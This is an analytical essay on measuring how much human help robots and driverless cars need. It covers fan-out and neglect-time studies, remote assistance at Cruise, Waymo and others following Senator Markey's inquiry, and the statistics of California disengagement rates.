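The experiment compared three ways of controlling a robot: steering with a joystick, telling it what to do at the next junction, and setting a series of waypoints. The researchers measured performance as progress towards the goal, as a percentage of the most the robot could have made at top speed. After 30 seconds of neglect, robots with waypoints were still performing at about 40 per cent, while the others were at or near zero. When people returned their attention to a robot, they could restore it to its best performance much faster with the joystick. But keeping a joystick robot at an average of 30 per cent took almost constant attention.

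Crandall and colleagues repeated the comparison of junction commands and waypoints with a real robot in a condemned building. Eight students drove it among boxes and played Tetris in between. Waypoints still needed less attention, but junction commands gave better performance this time, largely because errors in the robot's estimate of its position put waypoints in the wrong places. Which method is better depends on how much performance the job requires. A figure for attention demand therefore means little without the level of performance, because almost any robot needs less attention if worse performance is acceptable.

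The same researchers tested whether measurements of individual robots could predict how a team would do. They took neglect and interaction times from 13 people, used them to predict how quickly teams of three robots would finish a search, and then had 24 other people run such teams. The method allows a team only if each robot's neglect time is at least as long as the interaction times of all the others combined. Two of the delivery robots and a third robot with a neglect time of three minutes and an interaction time of one would fail this test, even though together they need only 65 per cent of a person's time. The third robot can't wait four minutes. (A person who visited it between the other two could manage all three, so the test is stricter than it has to be.)

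The predictions were close in simple mazes, but in complex ones, teams that relied on junction commands finished much faster than predicted. Their operators had parked robots in different parts of the maze and waited for a goal to appear near one of them. The method did not account for this because it treated each robot's task as independent. It still ranked the team designs in almost exactly the right order, so a designer could use it to choose between them.

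### Counting the robots at work

Olsen and Wood measured fan-out more directly. They gave each person 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, and recorded the average number working at once. The task was to find ten targets in a dark maze. Some early participants collected their pay without trying very hard, so the researchers switched to races between eight people in a room, with cash prizes for the first three.

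The three types of robot had identical controls. The simple robot stopped at any obstacle, the bouncing robot tried to slide past, and the planning robot worked out a route within the range of its sensors. The researchers ran one set of races with obstacles covering 35 per cent of the maze and another with 22 per cent. They calculated interaction effort as activity time divided by fan-out.

| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Interaction effort, 35% | Interaction effort, 22% |
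|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 3.06 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.77 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 | 2.88 | 2.69 |

Olsen and Wood reasoned that if their fan-out equation was right, interaction effort should depend on the controls and so be the same for all three robot types. They found no statistically significant differences between the types and took this as support for the equation.

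I think the calculated effort is simply the average interval between commands. It is activity time, the minutes of work each command produces, divided by fan-out, the average number of robots at work. Fan-out in turn equals the number of commands per minute multiplied by activity time. In the races, people gave commands at much the same pace whichever robot they had, so the number of interventions per minute of the race was almost the same for the crudest robot and the best one. Per minute of robot work, however, the planning robot needed about 30 per cent as many commands as the simple robot in the more crowded maze.

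The table also shows how much a robot's apparent autonomy depends on where it works. The planning robot's fan-out fell from 9.09 to 5.11 when the maze became more crowded, with no change to its software. Interaction effort also depended on the display, rising by 25 to 46 per cent when Olsen and Wood reduced it so that people had to scroll around the maze.

Another set of races tested a trick that Olsen and Goodrich had warned about, raising a robot's neglect time by slowing it down. A slow robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its operator can ignore it for longer. Cutting the simple robot's speed from 9 to 3 raised its fan-out from 0.89 to 2.54. But multiplying speed by the number of robots at work, as a rough measure of ground covered, gives 8.0 for the fast robots and 7.6 for the slow ones, so the operator was running almost three times as many robots without getting more done.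 The bouncing robots had a fan-out of only 1.62 at speed 15, compared with 4.44 at speed 3, but by the same measure the faster group covered nearly twice as much ground.

A more capable robot can also fail to save human attention if it is harder to instruct. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic and works alone for a long time. If writing the logic takes all morning, the longer neglect time may not be worth it. They see the same problem in robotics laboratories, where a robot may run without help for a while, but only after its designers have spent far longer reprogramming it. An analyst who starts timing when the robot starts moving will miss that work.

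Interaction effort also tends to grow with the size of the robot team. An operator has to decide which robot needs help next and remember or discover what it was doing, as well as work out what it should do and tell it. Software can choose the next robot, but it may choose badly. In one of Olsen and Goodrich's examples, a system that picks the robot making the least progress keeps sending the operator back to one with a broken wheel. Because the fan-out formula treats interaction effort as fixed, it can overestimate how many robots a person can keep track of.

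### Why predicted and actual fan-out differ

The 2003 formula also assumes that help arrives as soon as a robot needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that robots spend waiting (WT) to the interaction time (IT):

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

If the delivery robot waits two minutes for its two minutes of help, its fan-out falls from five to three.

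Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits, which don't appear in an intervention count, with twelve people who each supervised four simulated military aircraft. When an aircraft waited because the operator was busy with another one, the wait averaged 35 seconds. Much more often, the operator hadn't noticed that anything was wrong. Those waits averaged 264 seconds and made up 63 per cent of all waiting when the workload was low and 72 per cent when it was high. Some people forgot to give an aircraft its next command and left it circling.

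Including the waits reduced the predicted number of aircraft by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much the software helped with planning. The reduction was smallest with software that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. The largest reductions are uncertain because only three people used each version and everyone supervised exactly four aircraft. One version recommended schedule changes, and its users became so absorbed in following the recommendations that they lost track of the aircraft.

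Another reason the simple formula probably overestimates fan-out is that it assumes the person is busy every minute. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Under that limit, the original delivery robot's fan-out falls from five to 3.5. This matters for staffing fleets of driverless cars because remote assistants also need some time in reserve.

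But predictions can also be too low. In Crandall and Cummings's maze, the best teams had four to six robots. The 2003 formula reached that range only with the times from the largest teams. The version with waiting time gave 1.6 to 1.8 robots with any team's times, which is much too low. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found through mathematics and simulation that the largest team a person could manage was always at least as big as the fan-out estimate.

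Whether an estimate of how many robots one person can manage is too high or too low seems to depend largely on how neglect time was measured. Measuring it without users leaves out their early interventions, which makes the estimate too high. The estimate is too low when neglect time is measured with a small team of robots, because users who have little else to do micromanage them. The definition of the limit also matters, since the largest team that still gets more work done may include robots that spend much of their time waiting.

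In *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), Perkins, Johnson and colleagues split neglect time into two parts: how long the robot can work by itself, and how long a person thinks it can. The first sets an upper limit on fan-out. The further the person's estimate is from the robot's real ability, the further actual fan-out falls below that limit. In their study, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out, and the new model was more accurate. A follow-up, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), confirmed the improvement in a new, less predictable test setting.

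A person who misjudges how long a robot can work alone will either run fewer robots than they could or leave robots idle. Suppose a robot can work alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of help, so one person could run six. If the person thinks it can manage only four minutes and returns that often, they have time for just three. If they think it can manage fifteen, they have plenty of time, but each robot stands idle for five minutes in every seventeen. Making the robot more capable would not help someone who underestimates it unless they also expected more of it. Consistent with this, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) reports from three experiments that the match between a robot's ability and the way people divide their attention, not the robot's autonomy alone, determines how many robots they can run.

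Measuring the two times separately requires asking people for estimates. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a computer game that collects them. Players direct robots to collect keys and open locks, and before leaving each robot, they estimate how long it will work alone. In the first version, the true answer is already known from the robot's speed and the distance to its goal. Players can't watch the robots continuously, so the game can record when they are attending to one.

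The second version adds walls and traffic, and players may interrupt a robot before it has finished. The game then calculates the robot's self-sufficient time by adding the time it has already worked to the time it would need to complete its planned route. For example, if a player returns after ten minutes to a robot with five minutes of work left, its self-sufficient time is fifteen minutes.

Outside a game, there is rarely a planned route to project, so an early intervention shows only that the robot could have lasted at least that long. Suppose a hospital robot works for 20 minutes and gets stuck, and on two other runs a porter steps in after 10 and 12 minutes while it is still working well. The average run of 14 minutes fairly describes how long staff leave the robot alone, but it underestimates how long the robot can work without help, because it got stuck only once in 42 minutes. An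 estimate of 42 minutes per failure may be too high, however, since people tend to step in when they see trouble coming, as Olsen and Wood's users did at the dead ends.

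## Counting remote help for driverless vehicles

A driverless car has no test driver to take the wheel, but it can request advice from people in an operations centre. How often it gets that advice is its closest equivalent to a takeover rate. Companies almost never publish this figure, and when one does, the meaning depends on whether the company counts the requests that cars send or the help that people give.

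### What happens in a session

Most of the public detail about remote help comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey. In February 2026, his office wrote to Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and to May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which mostly work on passenger vehicles (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a truck that meets something like an unusual road closure requests help, and a specialist offers information or advice. The truck's software acts on the advice only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck should still reach safety by itself, for example by pulling off the freeway.

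Waymo explained in its more detailed reply that its cars request help when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when the software could confidently proceed. A free agent with the right certification looks at the scene and answers, on average within seconds. The software stays in control of the car in the meantime and usually resolves the question itself. It can follow, delay or reject any advice it receives, and the agent returns to a pool to wait for another car. In one of Waymo's published examples, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it, and merges only once the road is clear.

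Motional's cars come to a safe stop, then send a remote agent a request for help and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. If remote advice doesn't solve the problem, Motional may send someone to the car.

Some remote help sessions have little to do with driving. Waymo's agents also check whether a car is empty or clean, and at Tesla a passenger can start a session by requesting help.

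### Four places to count

An analyst could count requests for remote help, human responses, the resulting changes of plan, or the times a person directly controls the vehicle. In an invented example, a fleet drives 10,000 miles and its cars send 2,000 requests. The cars resolve 1,200 of these before anyone answers. People answer the other 800, approving the car's proposal in 500 cases and suggesting something else in 300. The cars follow 250 of those suggestions and reject 50. In two cases, a person moves the car by remote control.

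| What the analyst counts | Events | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 2,000 | 5 |
| Human responses | 800 | 12.5 |
| Changed plans | 250 | 40 |
| Direct control | 2 | 5,000 |

The company's cars request help every 5 miles, but a person has to move one only every 5,000 miles, so a critic could truthfully cite the first figure and the company the second.

In the broad sense, an intervention begins when a human responds, so a request that the car resolves alone does not count. Counting only responses that change the car's plan leaves out approvals, some of which matter a great deal. A car that would have waited behind a parked van until someone let it pass needed the approval, even though its plan stayed the same, while another car might have gone ahead two seconds later without an answer. The log can distinguish these cases only if it records what each car would have done without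 a response.

A person who directly controls a vehicle from a remote location is driving it rather than assisting it. Tesla allows this as a last resort. Its operators can take over only when the car is at or near a standstill, and they can drive it at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained agents prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company told Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training. The other five companies said that their staff don't drive vehicles remotely. A count of direct control would therefore be zero at most of these companies, however much advice their vehicles needed.

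### Cruise's figures in 2023

The best-known figure for remote help comes from a November 2023 New York Times report that Cruise workers intervened to help the company's cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. The previous month, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco had run over and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. California then suspended the company's driverless permits, and Cruise grounded its driverless fleet.

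Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied on the forum Hacker News. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* reproduces his comment and CNBC's report on it. Vogt wrote that the newspaper's figure was the rate at which cars *initiated* sessions. He said cars often did so before it was clear they needed help, and many sessions resolved themselves "before the human even looks at things". Many others were quick confirmations that a car could proceed, and a few took longer. He wrote that, overall, the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time.

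A Cruise spokesperson then told CNBC that cars started a session every four to five miles. Teslarati's *Cruise CEO explains robotaxi fleet's human remote assistance system* describes this as effectively correcting the newspaper, although four to five miles is within the range the newspaper had printed. The more important correction was to what the figure counted. But Vogt didn't say how often a person answered, which would have settled the matter.

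A Cruise spokesperson said that staff answered more than 98 per cent of sessions within three seconds. If that covers every session, few can have gone unanswered, unless a great many resolved themselves almost at once. Perhaps "answered" meant that an agent had connected but not yet looked, or perhaps the percentage left out sessions that ended early. Either way, the three-second figure measures how long a car waited for someone, not how long the help lasted.

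The frequency of sessions and their share of driving time give a rough estimate of how long each one lasted. At an assumed average speed of 12 mph, a car would start a session every 20 to 25 minutes. If sessions took up 2 to 4 per cent of that time, they lasted between 24 and 60 seconds on average. This fits Vogt's description of many quick confirmations and some longer problems.

If the 2 to 4 per cent is the share of a person's attention that each car takes up, then fan-out, or one divided by that share, is 25 to 50 cars per person. Cruise gave each person fewer cars than that. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* cites the company's figure of one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. At that ratio, assistants would have been busy 30 to 80 per cent of the time.

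This gap doesn't show that Cruise understated how much help its cars needed. Vogt wrote that the company had deliberately overstaffed its small fleet to handle local bursts of requests, and that a larger fleet would need fewer people per car. That is plausible, because one closed street can stop several cars at once. Keeping each person busy less than 70 per cent of the time, the limit that Cummings and Mitchell cite, would alone cut the range to about 18 to 35 cars per person. The 2 to 4 per cent figure could also overstate human attention if it includes time when nobody was watching an open session.

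*Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* argues that requests for help a few times an hour are not about safety and don't hurt the business. The commercial claim is easy to believe, since a person who can serve 15 or more cars costs much less than 15 drivers. The safety claim depends on what would have happened without the help, which a count of sessions doesn't show.

### What seven companies told a senator

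Markey's question was better than most of the public argument about Cruise because he requested both the number of remote sessions per mile or per trip and the proportion that led to "human input that alters the vehicle's driving plan". Together, these figures would have distinguished cars that routinely contact remote staff from cars that often need redirecting.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on companies' replies to his questions, concludes that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies" and that it was confident in its procedures. Tesla skipped the question but answered the ones before and after it, and said in closing that answering some of Markey's questions would reveal trade secrets. Nuro gave similar reasons for leaving out details, and also cited privacy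 and security. Zoox described how its remote sessions work but gave no rate.

Motional came closest to giving a number for remote help. It said that in 2022 about 90 per cent of its remote interactions concerned unusual static obstacles, and that the share had since fallen to about 6 per cent. The total may also have fallen sharply, but these shares alone don't establish that. The total would have fallen by nearly 90 per cent if the number of other requests had stayed level, but the same shares would result if the total had stayed level and the other requests had increased more than ninefold.

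Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how its system performs. It said the vast majority of requests resolve themselves before an agent answers, and that software improvements had materially reduced requests per mile. It also called the figures trade secrets, saying they would give competitors deep insight into its engineering progress.

If the request rate reveals little about performance, as Waymo argued, it is hard to see why rivals would learn so much from it. Waymo could reply that the competitive risk comes from detailed figures by city and time of day, but Markey had asked only for an overall rate. He had also asked what share of sessions changed the plan, which largely addressed Waymo's complaint about raw counts.

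May Mobility made a stronger point, that companies don't standardise these metrics, so the numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading". California's disengagement reports are good evidence for this worry. In the replies to Markey, Waymo described requests that its cars initiate, while May Mobility referred to the rate at which its *team* initiates sessions. That may just be loose wording, but this sort of difference would make a ranking unreliable. Still, the lack of a standard is a reason to publish a definition with the number rather than withhold both. A company that kept the same definition for three years could show its own trend without being compared with a rival.

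May Mobility also treats the figure as confidential business information. Competition is a real concern, but it is mainly a reason not to publish each company's figures. A regulator could collect them from every company under one definition, keep the details private and publish totals or ranges.

Another argument against publication is that it could make cars less safe. A company that wanted a better figure could program its cars to request advice only when completely stuck, leaving them to act alone in ambiguous situations where a second opinion might help. This would be like telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over. Publishing the responses and changed plans alongside the requests would reduce this incentive but not remove it.

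The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that if people frequently help driverless cars, the companies' claims about autonomy are weaker than they sound, and that the public needs the figures to judge the risks. The claim about autonomy seems right if it concerns how the cars work in practice. A service whose cars need an answer every 5 miles depends on its staff far more than one whose cars need an answer every 500 miles, even if the cars do all the driving in both. Frequent requests are weaker evidence of risk, because a car that stops and asks for help too often is annoying but may be safer than one that guesses.

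In his letter to Waymo, Markey also wrote that a former remote operator reportedly had to "disengage" the system and intervene about 30 times a day, although Waymo reported only 21 disengagements in California for all of 2020. He called the reason for the discrepancy unclear. The two figures probably measure different things, since a remote agent can advise a car without switching off its autonomous mode.

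Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, objects to the tone of the debate. After a Waymo executive testified about remote assistance at a Senate hearing that February, three people contacted Miller, satisfied that they had caught the company out. Miller is right that using remote staff is not scandalous, and the industry had discussed it openly for years. But if human help is a normal part of the service, companies have less reason to be secretive about how much they use.

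As of early December 2026, no company appears to have published the rate that Markey requested. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, 'Waymo' Empty Miles*, found that the public versions of robotaxi companies' California reports were highly redacted, leaving monthly totals for trips, passengers and miles. California's new immobilisation reports don't show the rate either, because they count only stranded cars.

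Waymo (2026) reported in September that, over 270 million autonomous miles, its system cut injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians by 93 per cent and those involving cyclists by 86 per cent. These figures are much more direct evidence of safety than a count of requests, but they measure the cars and the remote staff together, so they don't show how much of the result depends on the staff.

### What Waymo's staffing shows

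Without a published rate, people have tried to infer one from the number of staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, and more than four million miles driven a week. Human Progress takes the ratio of agents to vehicles as evidence that the system handles the vast majority of driving situations without requesting human input.

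A week has 168 hours, so 70 agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 agent-hours. Dividing four million miles by this gives about 340 miles for each hour that an agent is on duty. Waymo doesn't publish how long an agent spends on a request, but 30 seconds is a reasonable assumption, given its statement that exchanges typically last only seconds and the rough estimate for Cruise. An agent who was busy all the time could then handle 120 requests an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles that the fleet drives. Other assumptions give very different limits:

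| Agent's time per request | Agents always busy | Agents busy 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | One every 0.9 miles | One every 1.3 miles |
| 30 seconds | One every 2.8 miles | One every 4.0 miles |
| 2 minutes | One every 11.3 miles | One every 16.2 miles |

These are the highest rates the staff could handle, and the real rate could be far lower. If each request takes 30 seconds, Waymo has enough agents to answer requests about as often as Cruise's cars sent them in 2023. The staffing figure alone can't rule out a rate that high, but nothing suggests that Waymo's cars need nearly that much help, and Waymo's account of falling request rates suggests that they don't.

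The limit also applies only to requests that take up an agent's time. If most requests resolve without an agent, the cars could be sending several times that number. But the 70 agents include the team that handles collisions, police and towing, which leaves fewer people for ordinary requests.

Human Progress's conclusion is sound as a claim about time, though the comparison with 3,000 vehicles exaggerates it a little, because some of those are always parked or charging. At an average speed of 15 mph, again an assumption, the 340 miles driven per agent-hour would take about 23 hours. That means about 23 cars on the road for each agent, rather than the 43 implied by the size of the fleet. Even if every agent worked without a pause on one car at a time, people would be involved for at most about 4 per cent of the driving time, so the cars are plainly not remote-controlled. The staffing figures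 don't show how often agents help, however, because 4 per cent of the time could mean one long session a day or a short one every few miles.

Staffing ratios become even weaker evidence when a regulator sets them. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, partly because of concern about taxi drivers' jobs. The requirement later loosened, and Pony.ai reported reaching one for every 20 in early 2025. Much of that improvement could have come from the rule change. Rogers (2026) reports in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* that a revised bill from November 2026 would allow Washington, D.C., to set such ratios. If the city did so, a company's staffing there might reflect the legal requirement more than how much help its cars need.

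### One wrong answer

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. Children were boarding, and the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?", according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, which is illegal in Texas. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

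This was a minor event by any of the counts in the earlier example. It involved one request and one short response, with no direct control. Analysts could disagree about whether the answer changed the car's plan, since the car had stopped but was presumably going to continue at some point. In a fleet that drives four million miles a week, counting this event would not visibly change the rate.

The companies had assured Markey that their software would not follow unsafe advice. His office argues that the incident casts doubt on this, and it does, but the kind of advice matters. When an agent suggests a path, the car can check it against its sensor data, as in Waymo's example with the cyclist. In this incident, the car had sent the request because its software was uncertain about the same fact the agent got wrong, so it may have had little basis for overruling the answer. A cautious design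 could keep the car waiting after a "No" if its sensors still detect something like a stop arm, but the car would then sometimes wait behind a harmless parked bus.

Two other possible explanations raised by Markey's office seem weak: that the agent lacked a US driver's licence, or that a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. The agent was in Michigan, not at one of Waymo's centres in the Philippines, and Waymo requires all its agents to hold a licence. Waymo says the typical one-way delay to its American centres is about 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were still extended when the car drove off. The agent may have misread the scene or misunderstood the prompt. The NTSB is still investigating the cause, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months.

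A fleet that needs help less often can still receive more bad advice, because how often remote agents give advice is separate from how often they get it wrong. Suppose two fleets each drive four million miles a week. In one, agents answer a request every 50 miles and get one answer in 10,000 wrong, which makes 8 wrong answers a week. In the other, they answer a request every 500 miles and get one in 500 wrong, which makes 16.

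A car can also illegally pass a stopped school bus without any remote session. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that another car passed a stopped bus on March 25. If any of these cars passed a bus without requesting advice, the request count would not include that failure.

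The consequences of a session vary just as widely. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. A simple count would treat that session the same as a check for litter on the back seat.

The companies seem to have the records needed for a better measure. Waymo told Markey that it logs every interaction and assesses its agents on correctness and handling time. May Mobility searches its database for sessions that staff could have handled better, and Tesla audits a selection of sessions every week. A company could use such records to report how many requests people answered, how long they spent on them, how often their answers changed what the car did, and what share of the answers in a checked sample were wrong.

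## Computing a rate and judging what it shows

California's last disengagement reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. Three of the reporting companies, Waymo, Zoox and Nuro, make a good worked example because their figures differ so much. The miles and disengagements below come from Consumer Watchdog's tally of the state's data, *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

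| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 16,600 to 22,400 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,300 to 99,300 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570 to 735 |

An analyst should calculate the rate by dividing total disengagements by total miles. *Autonomous Vehicles*, by Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), gives Mercedes-Benz an average of 980 disengagements per thousand miles in the first reporting period. But *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, reports 1,024 disengagements in 1,739 miles, or 589 per thousand. Dixit and colleagues probably averaged the monthly rates, giving a month with little driving as much weight as a busy one.

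The rate should also count only miles in which the event could have happened. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) found that test drivers initiated 86 per cent of California's disengagements in 2022 and 2023, and a car without a driver can't have a disengagement of that kind. The state publishes separate files for cars with and without a driver. In the year to November 2024, driverless tests made up 552,895 of the 4,498,066 test miles, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Adding them to the other miles could raise the state's miles per disengagement by up to 14 per cent with no change in any car. Consumer Watchdog doesn't state which files its totals come from.

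The average distance between disengagements is also easy to mistake for a maximum. Consumer Watchdog claimed in a headline that Nuro "could not go 700 miles" without human intervention. If disengagements occurred at random at Nuro's average rate, about a third of 700-mile stretches would have had none.

### How much a count could vary by chance

Zoox's count of 20 is exact, but the same cars on similar roads might have had 14 or 27 disengagements in another year by luck alone. The 95 per cent interval is the range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well. Analysts usually calculate it with the Poisson model, which assumes that disengagements happen one at a time, that every mile carries the same chance of one, and that having one makes the next neither more nor less likely. If the rate is λ per mile, the probability of exactly *k* disengagements in *M* miles is

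$$P(k) = \frac{(\lambda M)^k e^{-\lambda M}}{k!}$$

If Zoox's cars averaged 12.2 disengagements over that distance, they would have 20 or more only 2.5 per cent of the time. If they averaged 30.9, they would have 20 or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time. Dividing the miles by these two averages gives the ends of the interval, about 99,300 and 39,300 miles per disengagement.

The precision of a disengagement rate depends on the number of disengagements, not on the distance driven. Zoox drove nearly eight times as far as Nuro, but its rate is much less certain. A company whose cars improve therefore has to drive further to measure its rate as precisely as before.

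Rankings often ignore the uncertainty in these rates. Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, reports 29,944.69 miles per disengagement for Waymo in 2020 and 28,520.34 for Cruise. Waymo's rate is based on 21 disengagements, which gives a confidence interval of about 19,600 to 48,400 miles. Cruise's is based on 27, which gives about 19,600 to 43,300. The intervals overlap so much that the data don't support ranking Waymo ahead of Cruise, and they are too wide to justify reporting hundredths of a mile.

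The real uncertainty is usually larger than the Poisson interval, because disengagements tend to cluster. The same roadworks, for example, may cause two disengagements in one car on the same day. If all of Zoox's disengagements had come in such pairs, there would be only ten independent events, and the interval would widen to about 33,000 to 127,000 miles.

An analyst can check for clusters by comparing months with similar mileage. Under the Poisson model, the variance of the monthly counts should be about equal to their average. If the variance is twice the average, the interval should be roughly 1.4 times as wide. Reading the companies' explanations helps less, because two disengagements with the same description may have had different causes. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, found only 312 different descriptions in 6,584 reports for 2023, because companies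 reused their own templates.

Software updates break the assumption of a constant rate. Suppose a company drives 50,000 miles with a version that disengages every 1,000 miles, then 50,000 with one that disengages every 10,000. It reports 55 disengagements, or one every 1,818 miles, a rate that describes neither version. Banerjee and colleagues found that rates in the early California data fell steeply as companies accumulated miles, so this problem is common. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) treats disengagements by companies including Waymo and Zoox as recurrent events, an approach that can let the rate change over time. Calculating a separate rate for each software version is simpler and often enough.

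### When nobody intervenes

Suppose a test car drives 10,000 miles without a disengagement. Its miles per disengagement are undefined, but the run still limits how high the rate is likely to be. With *k* = 0, the Poisson formula reduces to $e^{-\lambda M}$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$\lambda M = \ln 20 \approx 3, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda \approx \frac{3}{M}$$

By the rule of three, a car that averages three disengagements per 10,000 miles, or one every 3,333 miles, still has a 5 per cent chance of driving 10,000 miles without one. A clean run of that length is therefore good evidence that the car does better than one disengagement every 3,333 miles, but no evidence that it matches Zoox's 60,682 miles per disengagement. Showing that with the same confidence would take about 182,000 clean miles.

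The analyst has to choose which stretch of miles to count before seeing the results, because any fleet has lucky stretches. Under the Poisson model, Nuro's longest gap between disengagements in its 2025 test year would have been around 3,900 miles, six times its average. A company that advertised its best stretch would make its car look far more independent than it was.

A count of zero disengagements can't be interpreted without knowing how many miles the cars drove. Tesla told California that it had no disengagements in the first reporting period but, as Dixit and colleagues note, supplied no other data. Its cars might have driven 100,000 miles or none.

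The clean miles also have to resemble the miles the system will drive in future. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who describes this as assuming "invariance in a system and the way it is used". A clean run on wide suburban roads is weak evidence of how the system will perform in the city centre, even if the software stays the same.

### How the mix of roads can mislead

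A system can improve everywhere while its overall rate gets worse. In this invented example, a company drives 100,000 miles in each of two years:

| Road | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| City | 40 disengagements in 20,000 miles (one per 500) | 100 in 80,000 miles (one per 800) |
| Highway | 16 disengagements in 80,000 miles (one per 5,000) | 2 in 20,000 miles (one per 10,000) |

Both rates improve, but the overall figure falls from 1,786 miles per disengagement to 980, because the company moved most of its testing into the city. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A company could also raise its published figure by doing more of its testing on empty highways, even if both rates got worse.

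The best remedy is to stratify, or publish a separate rate for each type of road. If readers need one number, the analyst can standardise by applying each year's rates to the same mix of roads. For 50,000 miles of each type, the first year's rates would give 110 disengagements, or one every 909 miles, and the second year's would give 67.5, or one every 1,481 miles. The mix should match the service the company intends to run. If a system improves on one type of road and worsens on the other, the choice of mix can decide whether the combined rate rises or falls, so the analyst should still publish the separate rates beside it.

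Stratifying leaves fewer events in each group. With only two highway disengagements in the second year, the confidence interval runs from roughly 2,800 to 83,000 miles per disengagement, so the data don't establish that the highway rate improved. Splitting the data further by weather, time of day and software version would soon leave most groups with one disengagement or none.

There is some evidence that the type of road matters. Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020), in *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements*, found that system-initiated disengagements were more likely on streets than on high-speed roads. Ward's review mistakenly reports the opposite. But outsiders can't calculate separate city and highway rates for most companies, because California didn't require companies to report their miles separately by road type.

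### Choosing between miles, hours, trips and tasks

Two cars each need help once every 600 miles. One averages 12 mph in a city centre and the other 60 mph on a motorway, so the city car needs help every 50 hours and the motorway car every 10. Anyone planning how many staff to put on a shift should use the hourly rate, which is five times as high for the motorway car.

A passenger is more likely to care about the rate per trip. If a trip is ten miles, Nuro's rate is about one disengagement every 65 trips, Waymo's is one every 1,900 and Zoox's is one every 6,100. A rate per task suits delivery robots and software agents, whose work comes in separate jobs, provided the jobs are of similar size.

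The choice of unit can greatly change a comparison between different machines. Banerjee and colleagues calculated accidents per trip, assuming ten miles for a car, and found that Waymo's test cars did 4.2 times worse than airliners. The gap per mile would be much wider because a flight covers far more distance than a car trip. By the same method, the cars did 25 times better than surgical robots did per operation. (The paper's text gives 2.5 times, but its table gives 25.) Comparing a ten-mile drive with an operation seems to have little practical use.

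Companies can also inflate figures reported in some units. A car that drives slowly, like Olsen and Wood's slow robots, will last more hours between interventions. Reporting miles and hours together makes this easy to spot and takes almost no extra work, since the car logs both.

### What the three companies' figures support

Nuro's disengagement rate was about 30 times Waymo's and 94 times Zoox's, differences far too large to be due to chance. Because companies differ in what they report, these ratios don't measure relative ability. Still, Nuro's test cars probably needed more help on the roads where they drove.

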